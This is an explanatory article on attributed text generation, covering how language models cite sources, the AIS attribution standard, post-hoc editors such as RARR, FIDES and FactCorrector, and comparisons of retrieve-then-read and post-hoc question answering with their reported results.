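# Attributed text generation: how language models cite sources for their claims, and why the methods were tested mainly on questions with one answer

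## What does it mean for a claim to be attributed to a source?

In attributed text generation, a language model produces text along with sources that support its claims. For example, if someone asks when the first dinosaurs lived, the system gives an answer and a passage from an encyclopedia or a web page that contains the same information. The field is young. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers, of which only a few were from 2021 and 2022, 28 were from 2023 and 96 were from 2024.

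A claim is attributed to a source when the source is identified and supports the claim. The researchers who defined attribution deliberately allowed attributed claims to be false.

### Why language models state things without support

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing. Google, for instance, trained its dialogue model LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, as Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA*. Later training turns such a model into one that answers questions. The prediction task does not explicitly model whether the text is true, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Large Language Models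 Attribution*.

Language models can produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

Some of this error is built into the statistics. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved a lower bound on it by turning the model into a judge. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. The judge accepts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and its test material is an even mix of valid training text and random errors. Then

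error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the probability those texts have in the training distribution. Ordinary training tends to keep δ small. The fraction |V|/|E| is small too when a question has many wrong answers and few right ones, and a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one. So a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must also write wrong ones. In a simplified setting the hallucination rate comes out at roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, or more: if a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear again and again, and models rarely miss them.

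That bound applies to a model that has only been trained to predict text, and later training can lower the error rate a good deal. But most tests reward guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors. It answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained.

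### Source, snippet, citation, entailment

A fact that appears once in the training text is hard for a model to learn, but the model can copy it from a page it is given, which is why researchers are interested in outside documents. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who asks for the order of the Netflix Marvel shows. The system answers with six titles, from *Daredevil* to *The Punisher*, and attaches a Wikipedia paragraph that lists the series with their years. The Wikipedia article is the source. The paragraph is the evidence snippet, a short passage offered as support, and the web address printed after it is the citation, which identifies the source. Retrieval is the search for such passages, in a fixed collection or on the whole web. Researchers use these words loosely. Schreieder and colleagues found that 75 percent of the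 papers they reviewed refer to citing, 62 percent to attributing and 13 percent to quoting, and some papers use more than one of these terms.

The snippet must entail the answer. One text entails another when a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. A page that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres entails that the moon is more than 3,000 kilometres across, even if the figure 3,000 doesn't appear on the page. The same page does not entail that the moon is smaller than the Earth, because the reader would have to get the Earth's diameter from somewhere else. Entailment in this sense is looser than entailment in logic. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, describe it as approximate reasoning, and they have to assume that no source contradicts itself, since a self-contradictory source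 would support any claim.

### The "according to" test

Most later work builds on a definition called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google (2021) proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Suppose a system supplies a statement s together with a set P of passages from a larger collection, and someone reads the statement at time t. The statement is attributable to P if a generic hearer at that time would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". The time matters because the truth of a statement like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the year in which it is read.

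AIS first requires that a statement be interpretable in its context, because nobody can apply the test to a statement whose meaning is unclear. Suppose a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, and then asks how old he was when it came out. The reply "he was 25 years old" means little alone, but after the earlier exchange it means that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Linguists call this full paraphrase an explicature, and the test is applied to it. If the system had replied "the band was The Beatles", a hearer could not tell what "the band" referred to, and the reply would fail without anyone checking a source. A reply whose explicature is a question also fails, because "according to the source" must be followed by a statement.

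A short answer can be checked against a source only when it is combined with its question. In an example from Bohnet and colleagues, the question is "when did the first dinosaurs live" and the answer is "230 million years ago". Together they form the statement "the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago", which a hearer can check against a passage. Bohnet and colleagues base a research strategy on this equivalence. They reason that longer texts consist largely of such statements, so methods that work for short answers should also work for longer texts. They call this a working hypothesis and name some problems it leaves out, such as deciding which statements need a source and handling statements that rest on several sources together.

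The generic hearer is an idealization, and real people differ in what they know and assume when they read. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the whole trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim a hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim concerns the theatrical versions. In practice, trained raters apply the test, or a program called AutoAIS does so in their place.

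### Attributed but false, true but unattributed

GopherCite, a DeepMind system from 2022, supports its answers with verbatim quotations from web pages. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan. Human raters marked this answer as plausible and supported, although it is false. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of adversarial questions. Raters found 59.3 percent of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent truthful and informative.

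A strict reader could fairly object that the page reports a slogan and never asserts that anyone grows wings. Menick and colleagues write only that such claims are supported "in a way". Their instructions told raters to reject answers they knew to be false, which AIS does not require, but the raters' comments suggest that they saw the problem and passed the answers anyway. The system gives the false answer partly because it must quote something, and hardly any web page denies that Red Bull makes wings grow, so it has little to quote for the true answer. Ordinary factual errors cause the same problem, because a page that contains one will support a claim that repeats it.

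A claim can fail AIS without being false or made up. The journal version of *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from a question-answering dataset in which a person correctly wrote that "You'll Never Walk Alone" is a show tune from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The accompanying passage, about supporters of Liverpool Football Club, names the song and the musical but not the year, and that one unsupported detail is enough to make the answer unattributable to the passage. In the same article, raters could attribute only 54 percent of the interpretable reference summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* news stories to the stories themselves, although the summaries came from journalists' own highlights. Rashkin and colleagues suspect that the highlights drew on headlines, pictures and what readers already knew.

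Some true claims are harder to attribute to a source. Menick and colleagues observe that supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would require going through the occupations of every president, which is too much evidence for a short quotation.

### Why researchers measure support, and what it is good for

Although a supported claim can be false, researchers chose support as the standard because they could measure it. Bohnet and colleagues hold that judging factuality is hard for all but the simplest questions, and Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid absolute judgements of it. Their AIS measure assesses whether the source supports the statement, and a separate measure has to assess the quality of the source. LaMDA's developers, by contrast, counted a response as grounded only if *authoritative* external sources could support it, so their score also includes a judgement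 of source quality.

The division is sensible, but it leaves someone else to judge whether the sources are reliable. GopherCite took its pages from Google Search and treated them all as reliable. Menick and colleagues argue that a list of approved sites would not fix this, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest. On disputed matters, the definition of AIS also allows a statement and its contradiction to both be attributable, each to its own source.

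Attribution gives readers a way to check a claim. Thoppilan and colleagues concede that grounding does not guarantee accuracy, but a reader who can see the source can judge whether it is reliable and whether the system has reproduced it faithfully. A quotation is easier to check than a link to a whole page, which is why GopherCite quotes its sources. When Rashkin and colleagues surveyed their raters, many of whom had compared summaries with full news articles, the raters said that reading the source was the slowest part of the work.

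Attribution also helps the people who evaluate and train these systems. Bohnet and colleagues point out that without it, a rater who sees an unfamiliar answer has to look for evidence with a search engine, which may be impractical. The alternative is to compare the answer with a list of correct ones prepared in advance, but such lists miss correct answers that nobody thought to include. With a passage attached, a rater who knows nothing about dinosaurs can read two sentences and decide whether they support the date.

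A snippet does not show the reader or the rater what the system left out. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that several later studies failed to replicate. A quotation from it looks convincing to anyone who does not know about the later ones. A system can also present one side of a contested question as settled and support it with an accurate quotation.

### Citing a document and tracing training data

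Machine learning researchers also use "attribution" to mean identifying which training text led a model to produce an output. Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution, and they call finding sources that support a claim corroborative attribution. Corroborative attribution compares the content of a claim with that of a document, which can come from anywhere, including pages written after the model was trained. The result does not depend on the model, because the same documents would support the same sentence if another system produced it.

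Contributive attribution is a claim that a training document helped cause a model's answer. It is defined by comparing the model with a hypothetical one trained on the same data minus that document. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. Document *s* contributed to that answer if the model trained without it would give different information, such as "at least 3,000 kilometres". If that model would instead answer "3,475,000 metres", the information is the same, so on this measure *s* made no difference. Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect, often from the gradients used to adjust the model during training.

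The two relations can pick out different texts. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applies a gradient-based estimate of influence to a model with 8 billion parameters and a training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. The gradient method was best at finding the examples that influenced the model's predictions, but BM25, a classical search method that matches words without using the model, was better at finding passages that contained the relevant fact. The gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, so it may matter less for larger ones. In attributed text generation, attribution means the corroborative relation, which doesn't require that the model used the passage it cites. A citation that also meets that requirement is called faithful.

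### Where the sources come in

A system can search for sources first and write its answer from what it finds (retrieve-then-read), search while writing whenever the model determines that it needs evidence, or write first and look for support afterwards (post-hoc attribution). A model can also write references from memory without searching, but Li and colleagues cite a 2023 test of ChatGPT by Zuccon and colleagues in which only 14 percent of the suggested references existed. Of the 126 papers in Schreieder and colleagues' survey that draw on outside documents, 58 percent use retrieval before writing, 4 percent during writing and 18 percent after. In the remaining 20 percent, the user supplies the documents and the system doesn't search.

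## How can sources be added to a text that is already written?

Post-hoc attribution starts from a finished text, so it can be used with any language model, including one not built to cite sources, and the search for sources needs no access to the model's inner workings. But some of the text may be wrong. When no source supports a sentence, the system has to change it, delete it or leave it unsupported.

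The best-known system for adding sources to existing text is RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), built by Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022). One reason they didn't rely on searching before writing was that earlier studies had found that models given retrieved documents still add information from elsewhere, ignore the documents or contradict them. RARR follows the method of automated fact-checking, where programs already looked up evidence for a person's claim and corrected the claim to match.

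### Questions, pages and snippets

RARR needed almost no training of its own. For most steps, Gao and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples followed by the new text, and PaLM continued the pattern. One worked example is a passage that makes four claims about the nose: that it switches back and forth between nostrils, that it does so about every 45 minutes during sleep, that this prevents a buildup of mucus, and that the switching is called the nasal cycle.

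RARR first generates questions about the text. For the passage about the nose, the four questions are whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. The prompt gives PaLM six examples of this kind. Because PaLM's output varies from run to run, RARR generates questions three times for each text and pools the results. When Gao and colleagues checked 40 texts by hand, the questions covered every aspect of the text in more than 80 percent of cases.

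RARR then sends each question to Google Search and retrieves five web pages. It slides a four-sentence window across each page, stopping at headings, and treats each window as a candidate snippet. A smaller model, tuned on search queries and matching passages, scores how relevant each candidate is to the question, and RARR keeps the best one. In the example, the snippet for the question about frequency comes from an article that puts the average interval at about two hours, based on a small 2016 study.

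### The agreement check and the edit

RARR compares the text with one snippet at a time. PaLM receives the question, the text and the snippet, writes the answer that the text and the snippet each imply, and then judges whether the two answers agree. In the nasal example the answers are 45 minutes and two hours, so they disagree. If they had agreed, RARR would have left the text unchanged and gone on to the next snippet.

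When a snippet disagrees with the passage, PaLM names the part that is wrong and then writes out the whole passage again with that part corrected. In the passage about the nose, the interval becomes two hours and the other three sentences stay the same. RARR then checks the next snippet against the corrected version, and continues until it has used every snippet.

PaLM sometimes rewrites far more than necessary, so RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text. The nasal correction is well within both limits, since it takes seven single-character changes in a 170-character passage.

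However, the corrected sentence gives two hours as the interval during sleep, while the snippet gives it as an average and doesn't mention sleep. A strict rater could decide that the snippet doesn't support the sentence. The agreement check would miss this because it compares the two texts only on the question at hand (how often?), not on other details, such as sleep. Gao and colleagues wrote this example themselves to show PaLM what a good edit looks like.

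Finally, RARR puts together an attribution report of at most five snippets. If *S(q, e)* is the relevance of snippet *e* to question *q*, it picks the set *A* that maximizes

Cover(A) = the sum, over all questions q, of the highest S(q, e) among the snippets e in A

It does this by trying every possible set. The four snippets for the nasal passage would all fit within the limit of five. Pooling three rounds of questions can produce more than five snippets, and the formula then drops a snippet if the others already cover its question. Gao and colleagues chose that limit after inspecting 30 examples, in which five snippets were enough to support the whole text.

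### How to score a revision

Gao and colleagues score a revision on two things. The first is how much of the new text *y* the report *A* supports. They extended the AIS standard from whole texts to sentences. Raters give each sentence *s* a 1 if at least one snippet fully supports it and a 0 otherwise, and the score is the average:

Attr(y, A) = average of AIS(s, A) over the sentences s in y

The other is preservation, or how much of the original text *x* survives. Raters judge whether the revision keeps the intent of the original, meaning the type and amount of information, and ignore differences in the facts. Two passages on how Britain funds its health service have the same intent even if one puts the budget at £176.5 billion and the other at £118 billion. Pres_intent is 1 if the revision preserves the intent completely, and 0 if not. A second measure uses the Levenshtein distance, the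 smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

Pres_Lev(x, y) = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Pres(x, y) = Pres_intent(x, y) × Pres_Lev(x, y)

The final score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, which is low whenever either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × Attr × Pres / (Attr + Pres)

One test passage begins by naming Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur as the head of India's seventh central pay commission. Its second sentence reads "It was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016." RARR found a page that supports the first sentence and the 2014 creation date, but dates the report to November 2015. Only one of the two sentences was fully supported, so attribution was 50 percent. RARR changed 2016 to 2015, raising attribution to 100 percent. The edit changed one of the passage's 131 characters, so Pres_Lev is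 1 − 1/131, or 0.992. The intent is the same, so overall preservation is also 0.992. The harmonic mean of attribution and preservation is 2 × 1 × 0.992 / 1.992, or 0.996. For the unedited passage, with attribution of 0.5 and preservation of 1, it would have been 0.667.

A score based on attribution alone would be easy to game. An editor could replace the passage with any page from the search results. Every sentence would then have perfect support, because a page supports itself, but the user would have lost the original text. The formula also includes preservation, so such a replacement scores zero.

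### RARR against two earlier editors

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two other systems that search and then revise. EFEC (Evidence-based Factual Error Correction), which Thorne and Vlachos published in 2021, is an editor trained on claims and passages from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues gave it the snippets from RARR's search, so this comparison tested only the editing. LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, normally drafts a reply, searches, and rewrites the reply using what it finds. For this comparison, they gave it the test passage as its draft and let it do its own search.

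The passages were answers to Natural Questions, chains of reasoning for yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, and replies in conversations from the QReCC dataset. PaLM wrote the first two kinds and LaMDA wrote the third. The test set had 150 passages of each kind, and human raters judged attribution and intent.

| Passages | Editor | Attribution before → after | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
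|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

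EFEC raises attribution the most on all three datasets, but it discards much of the text. It reduced the pay-commission passage to one sentence giving the year of creation. One sentence is easier to support than two, so attribution was 100 percent, but the head of the commission and the date of the report were lost. EFEC probably shortens text because it was trained on single sentences, and Gao and colleagues expect that it would do much better with longer training examples. LaMDA tends to change the style and the subject. Its version of the same passage began with "I heard" and discussed the minimum salary of government employees. Its developers had never trained it to preserve a text, and Gao and colleagues say that the comparison isn't like for like.

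RARR preserved the original intent in at least 90 percent of passages on every dataset, while neither of the others did so in more than 40 percent. It improved attribution modestly. The "before" figures are for the unedited text with the retrieved snippets attached, so on Natural Questions the search alone found full support for about 35 percent of sentences. Editing added 8 points, which left more than half the sentences without full support.

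The harmonic mean also gives a high score to an editor that does very little. Suppose a system attached RARR's snippets to the Natural Questions passages and changed nothing. Preservation would be 100, attribution would stay at 35.4, and the harmonic mean would be 52.3, close to RARR's 57.0 and far above the scores of EFEC and LaMDA. On StrategyQA, the same calculation gives 39.4 against RARR's 45.9. RARR's editing makes a large difference to the score only on QReCC, where the calculation gives 23.3 against RARR's 41.5. So RARR's big lead over EFEC on the first two datasets comes mostly from changing little of the text. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, how much preservation should count depends on the use, and in a conversation, where many different replies would do, a user might gladly give up the original wording for better support.

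The automatic editor left plenty of room for improvement. Gao and colleagues corrected 30 of the Natural Questions passages by hand until they judged every sentence attributable, and still preserved 88 percent of the text. The harmonic mean of attribution and preservation was 93.6, more than 36 points above the automatic editor's score. The sample is small and the editors judged their own work, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

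They also tested whether the revised texts still led to correct answers. When PaLM read the revised Natural Questions passages and extracted a short answer, its accuracy was roughly 5 percent higher than with the originals. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell by up to 2.6 percent after revision by any of the three systems.

### What each step contributes

Gao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of RARR one at a time to see which ones matter. They used AutoAIS instead of human raters and measured preservation with the character measure alone, so these scores are higher than those in the table. The full system scores 68.1 on Natural Questions. Scores from three repeat runs had a standard deviation of 1.0, so differences of a few tenths are too small to be meaningful.

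Without the agreement check, PaLM edits the text after every snippet, and the score falls to 62.8. For example, one passage attributed the arrival of the crown-of-thorns starfish at the Great Barrier Reef to ocean currents. The search found a page on invasive species in general, which lists ballast water from ships as a major route. Nothing on the page contradicts the passage, but PaLM replaced the currents with ballast water. On StrategyQA, though, the score was the same with and without the check.

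Searching with the whole passage instead of questions scores 63.8, because the results tend not to cover the doubtful details. Searching with each sentence scores 67.8, as good as the full system. But sentence queries do much worse on the conversations in QReCC (32.6 against 43.1), where the replies are full of pronouns, which make poor search terms. They also depend more on Wikipedia, whose style many of PaLM's answers resemble. When Wikipedia is removed from the search results, the score on Natural Questions drops to 60.3 for sentence queries and 64.3 for the full system.

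Sentence queries also tend to find pages that repeat the claim. When one passage named California as the state that produces the most peaches, a search with that sentence found an article supporting it. RARR searched with a neutral question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", and found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. RARR then had to edit the text, which reduced preservation and left it with a lower score than the method that had found the supporting article.

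The size of the language model matters most for the editing. Using a PaLM with 62 billion parameters only for the questions lowered the score on Natural Questions by less than one point, while using it for the editing as well lowered the score by almost four. Replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing changed the results by less than 1 percent.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization (2026)* raises two general concerns about correcting text in this way. A model that both writes and checks a text may repeat its own mistakes, and using a single search channel makes the result depend on what that channel returns. RARR's results somewhat ease the first concern. When PaLM revised passages by GPT-3, the automatic attribution score on Natural Questions rose from 48.3 to 57.2, about the same gain as on PaLM's own passages (45.6 to 54.9).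 The test with Bing does less to ease the second concern, since both search engines cover much the same web.

### Where the edits go wrong

Many of RARR's edits are good, especially those to names and numbers. For example, it corrected the songwriter of "If She Knew What She Wants" from Henry Roth to Jules Shear. It also mostly leaves sound text alone. On Natural Questions, it made no edits to 90 percent of the passages that already had nearly full support.

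Some edits make a true sentence false. For example, one passage correctly stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, which was showing reruns. RARR replaced NBC with MeTV but kept the dates of the NBC run, which made the sentence false.

RARR can also break a chain of reasoning by correcting one step and leaving the later ones unchanged. When PaLM was asked whether Homer Simpson needs fingers from both hands to count to five, it reasoned that he has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand. RARR found a page saying he has four and corrected only the number, so the revised text concludes that a character with four fingers per hand can count to five on one hand. The edited premise has a source, but the conclusion no longer follows from it. RARR checks each snippet against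 the answer to one question and never checks whether the whole text is still consistent.

RARR also tends to keep claims that it cannot attribute, because its editor changes a claim only when the retrieved evidence disagrees with it. Some of these claims need no source. Gao and colleagues give the example "Video games require electricity", for which a web search returns pages on related but different topics because people rarely write it down. Other claims are made up and should be removed. Since the finished text comes with a list of sources, a reader may assume that they support all of it. Gao and colleagues recommend marking the unsupported parts, which the system could identify from its own scores.

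RARR hardly works on some kinds of text. The automatic attribution score for news summaries fell slightly, from 18.3 to 16.9, because the summaries were often about little-known people and the search found others with the same name. The score for explanations written for ELI5, a collection of questions from an online forum, rose only from 18.5 to 18.9. Many of those answers are opinions, and some rest on a false premise and would need complete rewriting, which RARR's limits on edits don't allow. RARR also treats a claim as attributed if any source supports it, even when other sources contradict it.

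### FIDES: searching with facts instead of questions

Later researchers worked on the editor and on the search. *PURR (2023)* replaces the prompted editor with one trained to repair errors that a language model has introduced into text. On Natural Questions, it raised automatically measured attribution from 44.8 to 59.8, compared with 53.8 for RARR. Because it made smaller changes, it also preserved slightly more of the text (91.0 against 89.6).

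*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that addresses two weaknesses in how RARR searches for sources. The questions RARR generates can miss facts in the text or concern things that aren't in it. For an answer about Mount Rainier, one question concerned the mountain's height, which was irrelevant to the answer. RARR also looks for a single snippet that supports a whole sentence, although a sentence with two facts may need two sources.

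FIDES first divides the answer into sentences and replaces pronouns with names. "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" becomes a sentence about Mount Rainier, because "it" is useless in a search query. A language model then breaks each sentence into sub-facts, short statements that contain one fact each, and each sub-fact becomes a search query. The next steps closely follow RARR. FIDES retrieves five pages, splits them into windows of four sentences, selects the most relevant window, checks for a conflict and makes an edit if it finds one. In the example, the edit moves Mount Rainier from Oregon to Washington. Finally, FIDES gathers the snippets for all the sub-facts of a sentence, removes duplicates and attaches the rest to that sentence.

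RARR's attribution score cannot fall when a system adds more snippets, even useless ones, so Yan and colleagues also measure precision, the share of evidence tokens that belong to snippets supporting at least one sentence. They combine the two scores as a harmonic mean. The following results are for GPT-3.5-turbo on 150 questions from each dataset. "Whole answer" means searching with the entire answer as one query, and "questions" means FIDES with generated questions in place of sub-facts.

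| Dataset | Whole answer | RARR | FIDES, questions | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Mintaka | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| StrategyQA | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

FIDES leads on every dataset, and the same holds with Gemini and two Llama models, where its average lead over RARR is 0.13 to 0.14. The sub-facts help, since the full system beats the version with questions on every dataset. But on the first four datasets, the version with questions already has a good part of the lead over RARR, so that part must come from other changes, such as bundling the evidence for each sentence. Bundling makes sense for a reader, who can look at two snippets together, but it also gives the automatic judge a longer text in which to find support, so the two systems' scores aren't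 quite comparable. RARR does no better than the single crude query on Natural Questions, and worse on WebQSP and StrategyQA, because so many of its snippets are useless.

FIDES has nearly all of its advantage over RARR before any editing. On Natural Questions, its attribution score was 0.665 before editing and 0.681 after, while RARR's rose from 0.508 to 0.556. On WebQSP, editing lowered FIDES's score very slightly. Yan and colleagues report "abnormal editing", apparently meaning results that got worse after revision, at rates from 20 percent with Llama 3 as the editor to 43.75 percent with GPT-3.5-turbo. They give no preservation score, so their results don't show how much of the original text survives. FIDES is better than RARR at finding sources for a text, but it doesn't solve the editing problem that RARR left open.

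When the judge assessed each answer as a whole rather than sentence by sentence, the evidence from FIDES supported half the answers on Natural Questions but only a fifth on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

### Deleting what has no support

Huang (2026) reviewed 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and classed only five as revising finished claims, though the selection leans towards methods that alter a model's internal states. Several systems from 2026 do revise text after it is written, and they differ from RARR mainly in how they handle unsupported claims.

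*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into single facts and searches for evidence on each. It then builds a network of the facts and pieces of evidence, with links showing which entail or contradict each other. The system uses the whole network to compute the probability that each fact is true, whereas RARR processes its snippets one at a time without combining them. Each fact in FactCorrector starts with a probability of 0.5. If the evidence lowers that probability, a language model corrects the fact using the evidence linked to it. If the probability stays at 0.5, the system marks the fact for removal.

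FactCorrector raised the share of supported facts by an average of 0.21 across four language models on a set of 200 questions and answers, many with deliberate errors. With Llama 3.3, the share rose from 0.78 to 0.97. These gains are impressive, but a language model that corrected the answers from memory, with no search, raised the share by 0.17. The program that finds errors for FactCorrector also calculates the final scores, so errors it cannot detect do not lower them.

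The human evaluation was less encouraging. In 30 cases, FactCorrector corrected 67.4 percent of the wrong facts but preserved only 60.9 percent of the correct ones. It therefore loses true statements, whereas RARR's problem is that it keeps invented ones. Nobody has compared the two on the same texts, since Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector against other correctors but not against RARR.

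Some recent designs take a middle course. The refinement agent in *Is Deep Research Reliable? (2026)* keeps supported claims, corrects contradicted ones, and either qualifies or removes the rest. The option to qualify a claim seems sensible, and neither RARR nor FactCorrector has it. With the citation-repair prompt in *Nomad (2026)*, the model leaves the text largely alone. It removes citations that don't support their claims, adds missing ones where it has evidence, and otherwise leaves the claim uncited. The system in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026 (2026)*, which writes fact-checking articles, revises a draft only if a quick test finds signs of weak support. This avoids checking every sentence but may miss errors in drafts that pass the test.

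Repair can also shrink the set of sources a text cites. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write short research briefs on a laptop and tried three repairs: dropping unsupported claims, rewriting them, and attaching different citations. As scored by a separate program, all three raised the share of cited claims with support from 0.44 to between 0.66 and 0.69, but the share of relevant papers that the briefs cited fell from 0.385 to between 0.27 and 0.30. The product of the two shares, which Chaganti treats as the overall result, rose only from 0.168 to 0.197 at best. None of the repairs could add papers that the search had missed.

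Even so, adding citations afterwards can compete with citing during writing. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model in nearly every method. On ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, the most advanced method that cites afterwards included 75 percent of the reference sources, while its counterpart that cites during writing included 37 percent. Human raters found support for every claim in 78 percent of the answers with citations added afterwards and in 69 percent of those with citations added during writing.

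On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, the order was reversed, with citing while writing scoring 94 percent for correctness and citing afterwards 75 percent. That result is hard to interpret, because citing while writing included only 27 percent of the reference sources, and under the definitions that Saxena and colleagues give, such low coverage should have capped its correctness at about 43 percent. The two methods also differ in ways other than timing. The clearest finding is that retrieval brought the largest improvements under both approaches. On FEVER, giving the model search results raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27 to 77 percent.

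## How can a system answer a question and name its source?

RARR and its successors begin with a finished text, but a system that answers questions can search first and answer from what it finds, answer from memory and then search, or name a source from memory without searching. Bohnet and colleagues compared these designs in 2022 on the same questions and the same collection of paragraphs. Searching first scored ten points higher than the next best design, and they concluded that attribution is harder when the answer already exists. Later experiments support this mainly for answers that come from memory.

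### The task

Bohnet and colleagues call the task attributed question answering. Let C be a fixed collection of text units, in their case the paragraphs of Wikipedia as it stood on 13 October 2021. A system g takes a question x and returns a pair

g(x) = (a, c)

where a is a short answer and c identifies one paragraph in C. The questions come from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches whose answers annotators marked in Wikipedia. Because the collection is fixed, every system chooses from the same paragraphs and other researchers can repeat the comparison, which a live search engine would not allow. And because c is a single paragraph, an answer that needs two paragraphs for its support can't pass.

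Raters apply the AIS test to each answer and its paragraph, with the question as context. If h is 1 when most raters judge the answer attributable and 0 otherwise, the score of a system on n test questions is

score(g) = (1/n) × the sum of h over the n questions

The test used 1,000 randomly chosen questions with five raters each, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Bohnet and colleagues found GopherCite's reported success rate of 80 percent hard to interpret, because its evaluation kept only 115 of 307 questions. Raters had skipped items in the rest.

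### Three designs and their results

The best retrieve-then-read system starts with GTR, a dense retriever that turns the question and every paragraph into lists of numbers and returns the 50 paragraphs whose numbers are closest to the question's. A second model re-sorts these paragraphs. A reader model with 3 billion parameters then writes a short answer from the top paragraph alone, and the system cites that paragraph. Both GTR and the reader were trained on the full Natural Questions training set, so this design needs a lot of labelled data.

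In the best post-hoc system, PaLM is given 64 example questions with their answers, then answers the new question from memory. The system joins the question and PaLM's answer into one query, GTR returns 50 paragraphs, and the system cites the highest-ranked one that contains the answer word for word. PaLM needs no further training, but the system still uses a lot of labelled data, because it picks the 64 examples from the full training set by their similarity to the new question, and GTR is again the version tuned on Natural Questions. A low-resource variant uses 64 random examples and searches with BM25, which matches words and needs no training.

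For the third design, Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM to write an answer followed by the address of a Wikipedia page. They trained it on the Natural Questions training set and on questions that another model had generated from Wikipedia sentences. The address identifies only a whole page, so BM25 then picks a paragraph from it.

| System | Labelled questions | Attributable answers (%) | With AutoAIS choosing the paragraph (%) |
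|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | full training set | 65.5 | 71.4 |
| Post-hoc | full training set | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Post-hoc, low-resource | 64 | 48.6 | – |
| Model names its own source | full training set and generated questions | 46.0 | – |

Retrieve-then-read beat the next-best system by 9.9 points, a lead far too large to be sampling error, even though its reader is less than a hundredth of PaLM's size. The low-resource system did surprisingly well given that it needs only 64 labelled questions. When PaLM named its own source, it did almost as well as the low-resource system, although it had to recall the page without any search.

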